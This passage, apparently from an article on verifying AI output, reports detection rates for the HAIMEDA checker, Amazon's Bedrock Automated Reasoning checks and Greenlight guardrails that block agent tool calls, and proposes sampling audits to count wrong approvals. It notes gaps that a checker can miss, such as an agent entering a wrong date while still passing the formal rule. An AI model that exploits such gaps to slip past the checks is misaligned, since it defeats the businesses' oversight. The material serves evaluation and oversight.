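In tests with 100 runs per component, the input check found every missing requirement, as expected from a program that works through a list of them. The patterns found 83% of invented values, and the sentence comparison found 72% of invented statements. The researchers planted these errors, so detection rates for the model's own mistakes may differ. The rates also don't show how often the system flags correct text. The input check took less than 20 milliseconds, while the sentence comparison took 16.6 seconds per chapter.

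The expert then wrote three reports with HAIMEDA and three without. Total working time fell by 30% and writing time by half, but final review time doubled. This trial of one expert and six reports shows that the system is usable in real work, but not whether the finished reports contained fewer errors.

### What companies report and what they leave out

Amazon's customer stories are also mostly about time. AWS News' *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* (2026) lists three:

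- Amazon Logistics, part of Amazon itself, cut engineering reviews from eight hours to minutes.
- The carmaker Lucid Motors cut financial forecasting from weeks to under a minute.
- FETG reduced the effort of setting up rules by 80%.

None of these figures counts wrong answers approved or correct answers withheld. Lucid's saving probably comes mostly from the forecasting software, since a checker can't make forecasts.

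Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes a preview of Greenlight, a newer Amazon service that drafts rules from company documents and blocks tool calls that violate the approved ones. Its reported uses are mainly plans. LoanLogics wants to use it to check that its agents follow mortgage policies, and Delta Air Lines plans to use it for airline policies.

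In ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, AWS chief executive Matt Garman claims that the logic leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". In Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*, his colleague Bice says more carefully that the proof covers only the rules and the system that the customer has specified. Bice's version is the accurate one, because an agent that enters the wrong order date breaks the shop's policy without breaking the formal rule.

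The performance figures for Amazon's services all come from Amazon or its customers, not from independent audits. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, argues in Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026) that customers who get their infrastructure, agents and security controls from one provider need their own ways to test whether the controls work.

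A company can learn from its logs how fast a checker runs, how many answers it approves and how often staff change the rules, but to find out how many approvals are wrong, someone has to work out the right answers independently. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer may believe a chatbot that wrongly says no refund is due.

The company could run a basic test by having reviewers who don't know the checker's verdicts examine 300 randomly chosen approvals. If they found no errors, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of approvals are wrong. At the reviewing speed and wages that Buliani and colleagues assume, this would take six hours and cost $240. By also reviewing a sample of withheld answers, the company could estimate how many correct ones the checker had held back.
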